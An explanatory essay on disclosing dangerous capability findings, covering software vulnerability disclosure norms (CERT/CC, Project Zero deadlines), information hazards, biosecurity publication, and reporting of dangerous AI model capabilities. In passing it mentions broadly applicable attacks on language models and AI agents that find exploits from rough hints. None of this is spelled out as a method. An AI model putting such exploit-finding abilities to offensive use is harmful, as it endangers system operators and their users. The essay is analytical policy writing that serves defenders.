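# Sharing dangerous capability findings so that defenders can prepare without arming attackers

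## What is a dangerous capability finding, and who handles it?

A dangerous capability finding is knowledge that a serious attack is possible or has become easier. It may concern a flaw in one program, a method that works against many targets, or an ability discovered in a new AI model. Defenders need this knowledge to prepare, but it also reduces the skill and time an attacker needs. People in software security, biology and AI development have therefore formed customs about whom to tell, how much to tell them, and how long to wait before telling everyone else.

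Most of the vocabulary comes from software. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, an exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is the change that removes it. A 2025 case involving SharePoint, the Microsoft software that many organisations use to store documents, included all three. That May, at a hacking competition in Berlin, a researcher from the Vietnamese telecommunications firm Viettel showed how to exploit a SharePoint vulnerability. Trend Micro, the security company that ran the competition, paid $100,000 for the discovery, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025). The timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft SharePoint ToolPane Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) shows that Microsoft received the report on 29 May and released a patch on 8 July.

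By July a fair number of people probably knew about the SharePoint flaw. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws so that their products can block attacks sooner. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro said the first notice comes two weeks before the monthly patch release. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that the dozen or more Chinese members heard at least 24 hours before the release. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by 7 July, a day before the patch.

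The patch did not completely close the hole. About ten days later, security firms noticed a surge of attacks. More than 8,000 servers were exposed at the time by one count, and just over 9,000 by another. Attackers got into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that designs and maintains US nuclear weapons.

How the attackers learned of the flaw remained unclear. Childs suspected a leak from the early-notice scheme. Microsoft investigated this, and its spokesman would say only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The attackers may also have found the flaw themselves, which security people call independent rediscovery. Each company that Microsoft told could protect its customers sooner, but telling it also added another place from which the flaw could leak.

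### Flaws, methods and abilities

The SharePoint bug was a specific flaw in one product. Findings of this sort are the easiest to act on, because the company that wrote the code can patch it, though each organisation that runs the code has to install the patch itself. The flaw can realistically stay secret for a while, because few people need to know about it before the patch exists. Secrecy weakens sharply once the patch is out, since an attacker can study the change and work out what it repairs.

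A general method works against a whole class of targets. In August 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety identified a family of attacks that applied broadly to language models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, cites these attacks as an example of what independent researchers can find. A way to evade sequence screening, which DNA synthesis companies use to check for dangerous orders, would also be a general method if it worked on more than one company's software. No single patch can fix every system a general method affects. Each developer or company has to learn about the method and then change its own system, and some may manage only a partial defence.

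A finding about a method is hard to keep quiet. Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities made public in 2018, behaved much like a method because they affected modern processors in general. Researchers and vendors spent months preparing fixes together, but the secret came out six days early, as the security practitioner Space Rogue recalled in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026).

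For an AI model, a dangerous capability finding is a test result. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and record how well it does. They often want to measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what it would be with the tools they already had. An ability can't be patched the way a software flaw can. The AI company can hold the model back, restrict who uses it or add safeguards, while everyone else has to strengthen whatever the model could attack.

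*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. It tells the government, and they use the model together to find flaws and patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, but achieves very little. The scenario was already plausible in 2024, when the paper cited an experiment in which teams of AI agents exploited previously unknown flaws in some real systems.

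The year in that story is the defender's lead, the time during which defenders hold a finding or capability that attackers do not yet have. A lab can keep its test result secret for that long or longer, but it cannot stop a rival from training a model with the same ability, and the cost of matching an older model keeps falling. It also cannot take back an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) contrasts the language model BLOOM, whose developers published its weights and code, with GPT-4, which OpenAI opened first to approved developers and then to others in stages. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a model like BLOOM after release, its developers can no longer restrict access to it.

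It is also harder to decide whether an AI test result counts as a finding than whether a given version of a program contains a flaw, because a model's abilities come in degrees and can grow when someone gives it better tools or trains it further. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* reports that many of the 66 experts interviewed for it independently complained that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, swamping the recipients, and others to stay silent because they doubt that the law protects a particular report.

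*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) distinguishes capability reports from incident and vulnerability reports. An incident report describes harm that has already happened, and a vulnerability report describes a weakness in an AI system that others could attack. A capability report describes harm the system could do to something else, and is ideally written before anyone has used the system that way.

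### How much to tell

Whoever holds a finding can share it at several levels of detail. The SharePoint flaw had something at each of them.

| Level of detail | What the recipient learns | In the SharePoint case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An attack is possible | Someone can break into a SharePoint server |
| Severity | How much damage it could do | Microsoft rated the flaw critical |
| Affected system | Which products or versions are at risk | Servers that organisations run themselves, and not the online version |
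| Mitigation | What to do about it | Install the update; if a recommended scanning tool will not run, consider disconnecting the server until then |
| Mechanism | How the attack works | The flaw lets an attacker get past the login check, through a component that the public advisory named |
| Working demonstration | A procedure or code that carries out the attack | The method that the researcher showed in Berlin |

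A proof of concept is a working demonstration that an exploit is possible. Microsoft used to send proof-of-concept code to members of its early-notice scheme. After the SharePoint attacks, it stopped sending the code to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. China has required this since 2021, with a limit of 48 hours. Those members remain in the scheme, but they now get "a more general written description", and they get it when the patch comes out instead of beforehand.

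At the other extreme, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes six flaws in the Linux operating system that became public in October 2026. One came with a working exploit that gives an attacker full control of a machine, and the developers had not yet merged a fix for it.

The levels are not fully separate. A patch is a mitigation, but a skilled reader can work out the mechanism from it and then build a demonstration. In the SharePoint case, attackers went further and developed exploits that appeared to bypass the patch.

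Reports on AI abilities share and withhold different kinds of details. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that a lab tell the government which model it tested, which tests it ran, the results, how much computing power went into training and what safeguards it plans. The report would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because they are trade secrets and a thief could use them to build a competing system. These details about how to make the model are the most sensitive, and most defenders don't need them.

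Even sharing the information in the top row of the table can do harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a bare idea, which may be enough guidance for a well-prepared reader. Bostrom argued that even proof that something is possible is valuable, because it makes others more likely to try to repeat it, as with the nuclear bomb.

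Drawing attention to information can also be hazardous, even when the information is public. An attacker has to search among countless ways of doing damage, so a defender who points to the most promising one has done part of the attacker's work. Secrecy does not reliably avoid this problem, because a clumsy attempt to hide an idea suggests that the idea is worth having. Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his typology is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

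Much of the information at issue is useful as well as dangerous. Research is called "dual-use" when its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Export-control lawyers use the term differently, for goods with both civilian and military applications. A vaccine study that also helps a poisoner is dual-use in the research sense even if it has no military application.

### Who is involved

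The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its *Understanding CVD* lists the roles in this process. The finder identifies the flaw and usually reports it too. The vendor is the company or person that makes the product. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, has a maintainer instead, often an unpaid volunteer. A coordinator helps when the finder cannot reach the vendor or when a flaw affects many vendors. The operator, whom CERT/CC calls the deployer, runs the software and has to install the patch.

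A distributor often sits between the maintainer and the operator, packaging other people's software and passing it on. The organisations that release versions of Linux are distributors, and they need time to prepare their own updates, but they don't always get it. According to Space Rogue, when news broke in 2014 of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used software, some organisations had been able to prepare, while major Linux distributors had to rush.

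Operators usually learn about a flaw late. In CERT/CC's breakdown of the work, they have no part in finding, reporting or checking the flaw, or in writing the patch. They respond to the public advisory. A server stays open to attack until its operator acts, but there may be thousands of operators for one vendor, and telling them all early would be almost the same as making the flaw public.

People who learn of a finding early normally agree to an embargo, which means keeping it secret until a set time. An embargo depends on trust and binds only those who know about it. In October 2026, a forum user broke an embargo on a flaw in the programming language PHP and later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

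In biology and AI, different people do these jobs. A DNA synthesis company is a defender because it can refuse dangerous orders, but only if it knows what to look for. An AI lab may be finder, vendor and operator at once, because it tests the model, built it, and runs the service customers use to access it. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, test models under contract, and independent researchers test them uninvited once they are on the market.

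Government agencies can fill nearly every role, including testing models, passing on reports, defending public systems and writing the rules. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes adding a clearinghouse, preferably inside the US government, that would receive sensitive reports, assess them and pass each to those who can act. Whether a company wants to confide in a government depends on which government it is, as Microsoft's dealings with its Chinese partners showed. The public, which includes the attackers, normally hears last.

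### Four approaches

These people have four main ways of handling a finding.

- Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom in software, means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or a deadline, which for Google's Project Zero team is 90 days and will fall to 30 in 2028, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*.
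- Publication norms in biology guide researchers and their advisers, among them a US federal board on biosecurity, in deciding whether dual-use results are too dangerous to print.
- Structured access lets people use an AI model under controls on who uses it and for what, without handing over the model itself.
- In their current reporting practice, AI labs publish a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, and may tell governments or outside evaluators more in private.

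## When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

Each of the four approaches withholds some information, at least for a while. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what attackers and defenders would do with the information. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere, the computer security experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships". Swire resolves the conflict by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

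For an army, disclosure mostly helps the enemy, because commanders can already tell their own troops what they need to know. Software has many scattered users, and nobody can order them all to install a fix, so a public announcement may be the only way to reach them. Secrecy also loses its value faster in software. A hidden trap works best against someone who hasn't seen it before, but a hacker can probe a firewall repeatedly with little effort or risk and learn from each attempt.

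### What the balance depends on

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed this idea into a list of factors for scientific research. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 but at first declined to release in full because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them objected that software security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

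Publication does little harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of this argument, in which a researcher publishes because another group soon will. If every group reasoned that way, everything would be published. They want the researcher to ask instead what the whole field should decide.

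Since 2020, attackers have become much more likely to find software flaws themselves. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that confidentiality matters far less now that attackers can ask their own AI model to look for flaws. The bottleneck for both attackers and defenders is then working out which of the model's suggestions are real.

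Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others still require a large investment. Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone": skilled enough to apply the finding but not skilled enough to have made it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who narrowly missed it, while ready-made code is most useful to beginners, since an expert could write it from the paper. A researcher can therefore publish a result and withhold the tool, though others may soon build it.

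AI agents are making even partial disclosure more useful to attackers. Willison (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a fix for discussion and saw probes arrive at a website about ten minutes later. Madhavapeddy's own agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of what it concerned, according to a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). If that holds generally, telling people only that a flaw exists and roughly where it is can give attackers most of what they need.

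The same two tests apply to defenders. A warning helps them a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses and its owners can't guess which one matters, but very little when there is one obvious way to attack the system. It also helps more if it prompts additional people to work on a fix.

That work helps only if an effective fix exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the whole system works. Defenders who can't remove it can sometimes detect attacks and stop or deter them, but some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.

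Finally, the fix has to reach everyone at risk. A website's owner can protect all its users with one change, but a flaw in physical locks is much harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

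Software flaws do well on most of these tests. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, and many devices install it automatically. Patches sometimes fail, as in the SharePoint case, but vendors can issue another. Research on making pathogens does worse, because some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe consider an extreme case, in which scientists in the 1960s published how to enrich uranium. The information would have helped more countries build bombs without helping anyone design a shelter.

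### Why AI may not follow software

Shevlane and Dafoe expected publishing AI research to favour defenders less than disclosing software flaws does. AI systems can imitate people, so someone misusing them often exploits an ordinary social habit. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices. That habit is useful, and nobody can patch it as they would a software flaw. Warning the public can also do harm, since people who learn to suspect fakes may start to distrust true information.

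Detecting fakes only partly protects against them. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that slipped past their detector were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. A system for spotting artificial voices might need to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people.

Publication can also help attackers more than defenders. Many attackers can't rebuild a model without help, though a hostile state may be able to. The defenders are often large technology companies with enough researchers to reach the same insight themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

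Their examples were about deceiving people, and the argument is weaker for a model that finds software flaws. Vendors can patch each flaw the model finds, so the software industry's disclosure customs can cover those flaws, but not the model's ability to find more. Corsi and colleagues similarly argue that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. A single rule for publishing "AI research" is therefore unlikely to work.

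### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, attackers who hold a finding do 100 units of harm a month until a defence exists. If the finding is kept secret, nobody else is told, so nobody builds a defence. If it is published, every attacker gets it at once. Defenders need one month after they hear of the finding to put a defence in place. Harm is totalled over 12 months.

| | Software flaw | Pathogen finding |
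|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers already have it | 30% | 2% |
| Share of harm the defence removes | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of secrecy | 12 × 30 = 360 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Cost of publishing immediately | 100 + 11 × 10 = 210 | 100 + 11 × 90 = 1,090 |
| Cost of telling defenders, then publishing after a month | 30 + 11 × 10 = 140 | 2 + 11 × 90 = 992 |
| Cost of telling defenders only | 30 + 11 × 3 = 63 | 2 + 11 × 1.8 = about 22 |

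For the software flaw, telling defenders a month early is the best realistic choice. A patch for widely used software rarely stays secret from attackers, so telling only defenders is unlikely to work, even though it appears to do less harm, at 63.

Giving defenders a month and then publishing causes less expected harm than secrecy when *r*, the share of harm that remains after the defence, is less than *p*, the chance that attackers already have the finding. Expected harm is 1,200*p* under secrecy and 100*p* + 1,100*r* with a head start followed by publication. Publishing after a month is therefore better for the software flaw, where *r* is 10% and *p* is 30%, but not for the pathogen, where *r* is 90% and *p* is 2%.

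Immediate publication is less robust. With the same patch, it beats secrecy only if the chance that attackers already have the flaw is above 17.5%. It also depends on how quickly the patch is ready. If the patch took three months, publishing at once would result in harm of 390, more than under secrecy, while giving defenders those three months in private would result in harm of 180.

In the pathogen case, either a weak defence or a low chance that attackers already have the finding is enough to favour secrecy. If the defence removed 90% of the harm, publishing at once would still lead to a harm of 210, compared with 24 under secrecy. If instead attackers had a 30% chance of already having the finding, the figures would be 1,090 and 360.

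The case for telling defenders about the pathogen is weaker than the table suggests. It saves only about 2 compared with telling nobody, so a 1 in 500 chance of an immediate leak to attackers would cancel the gain. A leak of the software flaw matters much less, because even the worst case, 210, is better than telling nobody. People who share biological findings therefore have much more reason than those who share software flaws to tell few people, and to include only those who can build a better defence than the one in this example.

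The example makes simplifying assumptions that could change the answer. It holds constant the chance that attackers know about the flaw, although they may find it later in the year, which would make secrecy more harmful. It also assumes that every attacker can use a published finding immediately. Both columns start from the same monthly harm, but a pandemic could do far more damage than most software attacks. A larger figure wouldn't change the ranking of the choices within a column, but it would make a wrong choice much more harmful.

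### The case for openness

Advocates of openness argue that secrecy protects weak systems. Their argument goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack. But they object to relying on this, because it creates a false sense of security and a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it.

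They illustrate this with anonymised data. Companies and public bodies used to release personal records after removing the names, although some researchers doubted that this was safe. This practice changed only after other researchers identified individuals in released data, including Netflix viewing histories, and by then nobody could take the data back.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical basis. In its model, well-meaning and malicious hackers are equally skilled and choose which systems to examine. The malicious ones generally gain more from finding a flaw, since they can exploit or sell it. A closed system is harder to examine, so mainly hackers who expect a large reward will try. With enough hackers in the model, malicious ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

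The result supports open design, but it doesn't settle whether to publish a particular flaw, because the model doesn't cover what happens after discovery. The model also assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost. Coordinated disclosure is the best reply to the argument about weak systems, because its deadline keeps pressure on the vendor without giving attackers a head start. Pressure achieves nothing, however, when the weak system is the human body, because there is no vendor to fix it.

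Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking claims. In spring 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly and described it as dangerously good at hacking. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that hinting at abilities without proving them could raise the company's valuation. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that a generally available OpenAI model was comparable, and the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Schneier still thought the underlying abilities were real and frightening.

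A lab can answer this objection without publishing everything. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate the evidence for a claim from material that would make misuse easier. This approach answers the objection only if the people who see the evidence are independent of the lab.

The third argument is that users can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. An operator who hears of a flaw before the patch exists can at least disconnect a server. If researchers warn of an attack but withhold their code, defenders may have to rebuild it before they can test anything. According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), 36% of a sample of papers on the security of language-processing systems were in effect closed-source. In *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Hugging Face extends the argument to whole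 models, which it wants defenders to have on the same terms as attackers. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

A warning helps only people who can act on it, and they often need to know how to mitigate the danger more than how it works. Too many warnings can also do harm. In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, Shah (2026), a security researcher and company founder, complains that publicity for flaws unsuited to mass attacks is exhausting defenders, who may then react slowly to a serious one.

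### The case for restraint

The case for withholding findings is strongest where defences are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and says that AI may increase it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for risks of this kind. Publication is also irreversible, so waiting keeps both options open.

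The best argument against secrecy is that it keeps out people who might improve the defence. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges that pandemic countermeasures may need global collaboration, and suggests international consortia. This is a good reason to tell more defenders, though it doesn't show that everyone else needs the details.

In software, the case for restraint rests more on how slowly people install fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that lag behind in security, notes that attackers already have more vulnerabilities than they can exploit. If they lack labour, a working exploit helps them more than news of another flaw. However, Valsorda observes that AI can also supply that labour. This weakens the case for withholding an exploit from software experts, but it does little to help operators who still haven't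 installed the patch.

Openness advocates also distrust the people who ask for secrecy. Park and Park note that vendors have commercial reasons to keep flaws quiet, and that AI companies have adopted similar arguments. That is a reason to have someone other than the vendor set the deadline, but it doesn't show that a particular finding is safe to publish.

### When many people hold the same finding

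Several people may hold the same finding, and any one of them can publish it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that this leads to too much publication even if everyone means well, because the person with the most optimistic estimate of the benefits decides for the whole group. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

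One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the weapon.

The chance that somebody publishes a harmful finding rises quickly with the number of people who hold it. Suppose that publishing does net harm, with a true value of −1, and that each holder independently estimates this value with a normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each holder then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication worthwhile, and an 84% chance of holding back. The chance that all *N* of them hold back is 0.84 to the power *N*, so the chance that somebody publishes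 is about 50% with four holders, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

Holders can reduce the risk by comparing their reasoning, although discussing a finding may spread it. They can also vote or let one person decide. Choosing that person by a trait unrelated to optimism, such as height, would remove the bias. If holders can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before publishing. In a version of the model where publication is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two holders should publish only if they estimate its value to be at least 0.54. With four holders, the threshold rises to about 1.

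The calculation assumes that the holders make independent errors. If they all rely on the same analysis, twenty people add much less risk than the formula implies. The calculation also assumes that the harm of publication stays fixed as the number of holders rises, but a flaw that twenty honest researchers have found is probably known to some attackers, so publishing it does less additional harm. If publication requires everyone's agreement, the bias reverses because the most pessimistic holder decides.

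Researchers' self-interest could make the problem worse than it is in the model. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a paper revealing a surprising weakness is easier to publish than one describing a gradual improvement in defence. Researchers with an attack to report may therefore have a career reason to judge publication favourably.

Some historical cases count against holding back whenever others disagree. Bostrom and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay answering them, argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone urging caution should point to specific harms. That is fair for most science and politics, but the essay itself allows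 that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite doubts, because later trials exist to catch dangerous side effects. The curse matters most where no such check follows, especially with new technologies, weak regulation or a small chance of an enormous disaster. Armstrong saw that small chance of disaster in research on making flu viruses more dangerous, and criticised its defenders for relying on reviews built for ordinary science.

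## How does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) gives defenders a private head start, which was the best realistic choice for the software flaw in the worked example above. CERT/CC describes CVD as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until no further action is needed and no one else needs to know.

### From private report to publication

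The finder first writes to the vendor or maintainer. Project Zero (2019) includes a detailed technical description and its publication deadline in that message. A finder who wants help can ask CERT/CC to make contact instead. CERT/CC may decline if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it has the final say over its own advisory, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

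The vendor then tries to reproduce the flaw and works out which versions it affects. Sometimes the vendor calls the bug invalid or declines to fix it. In those cases Project Zero publishes the details immediately, reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't treat as a security problem needs no secrecy. It says this policy has led vendors to assess its reports more carefully.

The next step is to rate the flaw's severity. Many vendors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. This helps the vendor decide what to fix first. In *Policy and Disclosure*, which sets out Project Zero's latest rules, Silvanovich (2026) argues that severity shouldn't decide how long a flaw stays secret, because it doesn't affect whether attackers will find the flaw. That is true, but expected harm also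 depends on the damage, so a shorter deadline for severe flaws could still be justified if it leads to a faster patch.

The vendor writes and tests the patch, often with the finder's help. Project Zero's researchers have found several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Distributors and companies that build the code into their own products need the patch too, so CERT/CC and the vendor try to pass it to them privately before publication.

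People disagree about how widely to share at this stage. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows early sharing with anyone trusted who can contribute to the solution, such as other vendors, outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors and critical infrastructure sites at risk. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties and asks vendors not to share them unnecessarily, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. But when the same flaw affects many vendors' products, someone has to tell them all, and CERT/CC often handles such cases.

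One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC shows its draft advisory to the vendor and the finder. The vendor or CERT/CC assigns the flaw a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. The advisory comes out on the agreed date, usually with the patch. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds an entry, which operators can check against the software they run.

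Full technical details may come later. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch so that users could install it. It now publishes 90 days after reporting the flaw, regardless of whether or when the vendor patches it, so users have 43 days to install a patch released on day 47 and none if it is released on day 90. Project Zero publishes details of fixed flaws because defenders can use them to test the patch and detect attacks, while attackers can usually work them out from the patch. It also releases proof-of-concept code, but this typically covers only one of the several flaws that a real attack would have to combine.

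### Silent vendors and active attacks

If a vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that build on the vendor's code, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes. It usually publishes 45 days after it first tried to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It allows more time when the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

Once attackers are exploiting a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps their victims from protecting themselves. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens the disclosure window to seven days in such cases, and CERT/CC also usually publishes sooner. A week may be too short to produce a good patch, but it can be enough to work out a temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature. If one group is quietly using the flaw against a few targets, publishing on the first day could bring in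 many more attackers.

### How the deadlines arose

In its early years, CERT/CC generally did not publicize a flaw until the vendor had a patch. Critics complained that vendors took months to fix flaws or ignored them. Bugtraq, an email list started in 1993, gave these critics a place to publish full details of flaws. Supporters of full disclosure argued that publicity made vendors act and let operators protect themselves, while vendors objected that it armed attackers.

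*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted to Bugtraq in October 2000, set out a compromise in which CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch, except in unusual circumstances. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits. CERT/CC thought 45 days was already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit wouldn't help. It also feared that without a reliable route to publication, researchers would release flaws themselves to force vendors to act.

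Google's researchers continued to let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. When Google set up Project Zero in 2014, the team adopted a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, 2,131 of its reports had fallen under the deadline, and it had published only 95 of them without a patch, a success rate of 95.5%.

Project Zero credits its 90-day deadline with making one vendor respond 40% faster and another double the regularity of its security updates. However, Project Zero had no comparison group, and it acknowledges that some vendors have fixed the bugs it reported at the expense of bugs reported without a deadline. An unknown researcher who sets the same deadline may not get the same response.

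Project Zero has revised its rules several times. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period, after a vendor's monthly patch release fell two days past a deadline. In 2021 it added the 30-day wait after a patch. In November 2026 it abolished both and announced that the window would fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028, mainly because AI has made attackers faster. Three days after that announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) made a similar cut. Project Zero still allows exceptions where delay would prevent harm on a huge scale, but it has granted only five in twelve years.

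### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The trial was meant to close an "upstream patch gap" (Willis, 2025). For example, a chip maker may have fixed its driver while phone makers have not yet added the fix to their own updates. The announcement names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and deadline, but no technical details. A phone maker that sees its supplier named knows to ask about a fix.

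Project Zero has kept the practice under its new policy. On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* list showed 44 open reports. Apple had received 33 of them, mostly about code that handles images. Another six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. It is hard to tell whether the announcements have closed the gap, because for most of the fixed flaws the list gives "Unknown" as the date the first user's device was protected.

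Willis didn't expect the announcements to help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. That argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Thirty reports about Apple's image code could show attackers where to point an AI agent, and Madhavapeddy's experience with OCaml suggests that a rough hint can be enough.

### Why a deadline can beat both extremes

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how vendors respond to disclosure deadlines. In this model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC sets a deadline, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Users are exposed until the patch arrives, but releasing it sooner costs the vendor more. Because the vendor bears only part of users' losses, through lost sales and damage to its reputation, it tends to patch later than would be best for society as a whole.

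A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why the best disclosure deadline is longer than zero days but finite. Suppose that producing a patch in *t* days costs the vendor 3,600/*t*. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it themselves do damage worth 1 a day. Once it is public, the damage rises to 9 a day. The patch ends the damage immediately, and the vendor bears one ninth of the damage that occurs.

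With no deadline, the vendor minimises 3,600/*t* + *t*/9 by patching on day 180. The total including everyone's losses is 3,600/*t* + *t*, which is lowest when the patch comes on day 60. Publication raises the vendor's share of the daily damage from one ninth to all of it, so the vendor is then willing to pay for a patch by day 60, but no sooner.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of making the patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
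|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Day 60 | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| None | Day 180 | 20 | 180 | 200 |

With a deadline of 60 or 90 days, the vendor patches just in time, so the threat of publication works without exposing anybody. A deadline that is too short does much more harm here than one that is slightly too long, because the vendor misses it and publication informs attackers before users have a patch. If the vendor bore all the damage itself, it would choose to patch on day 60 without a deadline.

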